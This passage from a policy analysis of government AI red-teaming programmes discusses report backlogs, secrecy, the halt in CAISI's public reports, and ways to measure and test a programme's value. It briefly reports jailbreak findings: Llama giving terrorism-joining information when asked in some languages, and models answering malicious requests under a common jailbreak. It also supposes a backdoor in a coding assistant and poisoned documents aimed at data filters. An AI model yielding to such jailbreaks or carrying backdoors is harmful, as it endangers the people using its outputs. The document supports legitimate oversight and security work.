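The NCSC and UK AISI warn that having such a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer, and that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work. The two warnings are connected because a backlog of reports can leave flaws unrepaired. As a rough example, a developer that receives 200 reports a week, each taking two hours to check, needs ten people working 40-hour weeks. With only five, its backlog grows by 100 reports a week. Some of the unchecked reports will describe working attacks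 that the people who sent them still know how to use.

The two agencies leave several questions open, including what to pay participants, how to judge a flaw's severity without knowing where the model is used, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how public a programme should be.

### How much to keep secret

Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of their exercises and share only anonymised lessons among the participating companies, because detailed results would show adversaries how to attack. An account of how a red team reached one developer's training data could be nearly as useful to a foreign intelligence service as to the developer. Secrecy probably also makes companies more willing to volunteer.

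In a pilot with two companies, leaving out names wouldn't hide the companies' results from each other, because each would know that any lesson from somebody else's test came from the other. It would also remove most of the pressure to repair flaws, because customers couldn't read that a named developer's flaw was "reported in March, still open in June". Outside researchers can't check secret results, so a mistaken test could mislead officials for years.

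A sponsor can avoid much of this conflict by publishing whether the developer repaired a flaw and withholding how the attack works. GAO published only some details of its covert test of chatbots. It withheld the prompts, which kept attackers from copying them, but it also left the platforms unnamed in the detailed findings, so customers couldn't tell which product had done what.

Officials can also use secrecy to avoid political conflict. In the 2024 red-team exercise at the CAMLIS security conference, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of products that included Meta's Llama model, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Llama, for instance, would share information about joining terrorist groups if asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. NIST never published the completed report. People familiar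 with it told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former NIST employee said releasing such studies was "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST declined to comment.

The companies' representatives attended the exercise, so they could have started repairs immediately. A developer who wasn't there, but whose model had the same weakness in Marathi, got no warning from NIST's report.

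### The halt in CAISI's public reports

In early June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. People familiar with the matter said the halt would apply while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, and that CAISI was still testing models internally. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. The White House had already made CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

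The halt was partial. CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on 8 July and published its findings. On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on another Chinese model. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to hack.

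There is a reasonable case for treating these models differently. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't repair every copy, so a public warning is one of the few useful things a tester can provide. But the Kimi report doesn't show how well American safeguards work, because the testers had switched them off to measure what the models could do. NIST did compare safeguards in an earlier report, in September 2025, which found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

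Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd supported the NSA's role in testing and wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

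Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August. He asked for the specific justification for blocking the reports and requested a reply by 1 September. He also complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study these and publish the results "as appropriate". The 2025 DeepSeek report had included such results.

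Five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August about the government's limits on access to advanced models. They requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. That format would also be sensible for test results. The public part could give the number of flaws and how far repairs have progressed, and the annex could explain the attacks.

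Neither Budd nor Khanna appears to have received a public explanation. The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August, which weakens the case for a pause during implementation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, still described the centre as having stopped publishing in November. The White House didn't answer the reporter's specific questions about the centre. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the administration also refused to give a non-profit key documents about the framework, despite reaching an agreement in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

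Democrats take control of both houses in January and could demand answers, but it isn't settled who would ask. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own areas of responsibility.

The public may have lost less information about flaws in American models than the word "halt" suggests, because CAISI already gave developers those results in confidence. Outsiders learned about such flaws mostly from the companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on several 2026 models list multiple flaws that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found nothing, or the companies may have left its findings out. Neither the companies nor other parts of government have a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, so publishing them was one of the few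 ways CAISI could have put pressure on a developer.

### Measuring what a programme achieves

A sponsor could learn most of what it needs to know about a programme's value from five figures. None of the programmes discussed so far appears to publish all five, and most publish none.

| Measure | Closest published figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the developer had missed | More than a dozen UK AISI reports to OpenAI in 2025 | How many flaws they contained, and how many OpenAI already knew about |
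| Share repaired | None | The whole figure |
| Time to repair | One business day for CAISI's findings on ChatGPT Agent | Times for less successful cases |
| Share still closed on retest | None; UK AISI publishes the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak | Whether particular repairs held |
| Cost per serious flaw | $55,000 in prizes for the four people who beat every level of Anthropic's challenge | Staff time and computing |

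CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which is its best-known figure. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in each of three fiscal years. Evaluations therefore cost at most about $750,000 each on average, and the true average must be lower because CAISI also works on standards and research. Neither the count nor the cost measures whether the tests made any model safer.

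The choice of what to count can change a programme's apparent value tenfold. Suppose a $6 million programme finds 50 flaws:

| What the sponsor counts | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws found | 50 | $120,000 |
| Flaws the developer didn't know about | 30 | $200,000 |
| Those it then repaired | 24 | $250,000 |
| Repairs that survived a retest | 15 | $400,000 |
| Surviving repairs of serious flaws | 5 | $1.2 million |

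The last row is the best measure of what the public got for its money, although a programme seeking more funding would prefer the first. It can still mislead a sponsor who uses it to compare different kinds of test. Anthropic paid less than $14,000 in prizes for each person who beat every level, but a programme that spent $5 million to close one route into a developer's training data might be better value.

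To find out which flaws the developer had missed, the sponsor can ask the developer to deposit a sealed list of known flaws before the test. Without this list, the developer could claim afterwards that it already knew about every flaw the test found. Each entry should contain enough detail to reproduce the flaw, so a vague entry such as "jailbreaks in other languages" doesn't count.

Average repair times can also mislead if they count only completed repairs. A developer that repairs six of ten flaws within ten days and leaves the other four open for months can truthfully report an average of ten days or less. Publishing the share of all flaws repaired within 30 and 90 days would reveal the four left open.

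### When would $250 million be worth spending?

If the danger is an attack that would cause $50 billion of damage, IFP's $250 million pilot pays for itself by lowering the chance of that attack by half a percentage point:

$250 million / $50 billion = 0.5%

Nobody knows, even roughly, how large the loss would be or how much the pilot would reduce its probability. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a backdoor in a coding assistant that goes undiscovered for nine months. Companies and the government then have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which code is safe. If a million engineers spent three months on this at $15,000 a month each, the work would cost $45 billion, before counting any damage from the attack itself. If 100,000 engineers could do it in one month, it would cost $1.5 billion, and the pilot would have to lower the chance of the attack by almost 17 percentage points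 to break even.

The possible reduction also depends on how likely the attack was to begin with. This table shows what share of the original risk the pilot would have to remove to break even:

| Chance of the attack without the pilot | $5 billion loss | $50 billion loss | $500 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | Impossible | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1% | Impossible | Impossible | 50% |

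A supporter and a sceptic could each choose a believable row and column and reach opposite conclusions.

The pilot's value depends on repairs as much as on discoveries. Suppose the chance of a $50 billion attack is 5%, and the pilot finds the flaws responsible for 40% of that risk. If developers repair the flaws behind half of that 40%, and two-thirds of the repairs hold, the chance falls by 0.67 percentage points, which is worth about $333 million. If they repair only a quarter, the benefit is about $167 million and the pilot costs more than it saves, even though the red teams did the same work. A sponsor should also subtract the value of whatever the developers would have found and repaired without the pilot.

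A cheaper exercise can justify its cost with a much smaller reduction in risk. The two-company pilot with red teams the size of criminal groups, whose attacks would cost up to $4 million, would need to lower the chance of a $50 billion loss by only 0.008 percentage points. This is a good reason to start small, but a weak argument for any particular programme, because someone could claim a reduction that small for almost any cheap safety project and nobody could prove them wrong.

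Nobody could observe the half-point reduction either. A study would need about 28,000 developers in the programme and another 28,000 outside it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4.5%. Banerjee and Aarne name five frontier developers, so a practical test has to measure something that happens more often than a catastrophe.

### A fair test of the programme

Banerjee and Aarne's plan to add companies year by year would let a sponsor compare those that have been through the programme with those still waiting. The sponsor would persuade all five frontier developers to agree in advance, then draw lots to decide which two go first. A separate team would give all five the same short test, such as sending planted documents through their data filters, before the programme starts and again after a year.

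Suppose every company's filters catch 60% of the planted documents at first. A year later, they catch 85% at the two companies in the programme and 70% at the three still waiting to join. The waiting companies improved by 10 points without the programme, so the best estimate of its effect is 15 points instead of 25.

Five companies are too few for much confidence in the result. There are ten ways to choose two from five, so even if the programme did nothing, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the two companies drawn by lot were the ones that would have improved most anyway. If companies volunteered to go first, the comparison would be less reliable, because the volunteers might already be improving faster than the rest.

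The waiting companies may strengthen their defences early because they know their turn is coming, and the anonymised lessons from the first two companies will help them. Both effects make the programme look less useful than it is. The sponsor should still share serious flaws immediately, because leaving a company exposed to a known one for the sake of a cleaner comparison would be indefensible. It should record who received each warning and, to reduce the second effect, withhold minor lessons for a year.

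Choosing systems at random, instead of companies, would give a larger sample. If five developers each had four systems, such as data filters, staff accounts, checkpoint storage and the public product, the sponsor could test ten of the 20 in the first year and the other ten in the second. But the same security staff may look after several systems, so a lesson from one would quickly spread to the others. Different systems also need different measures, which the sponsor would have to choose before seeing any results.
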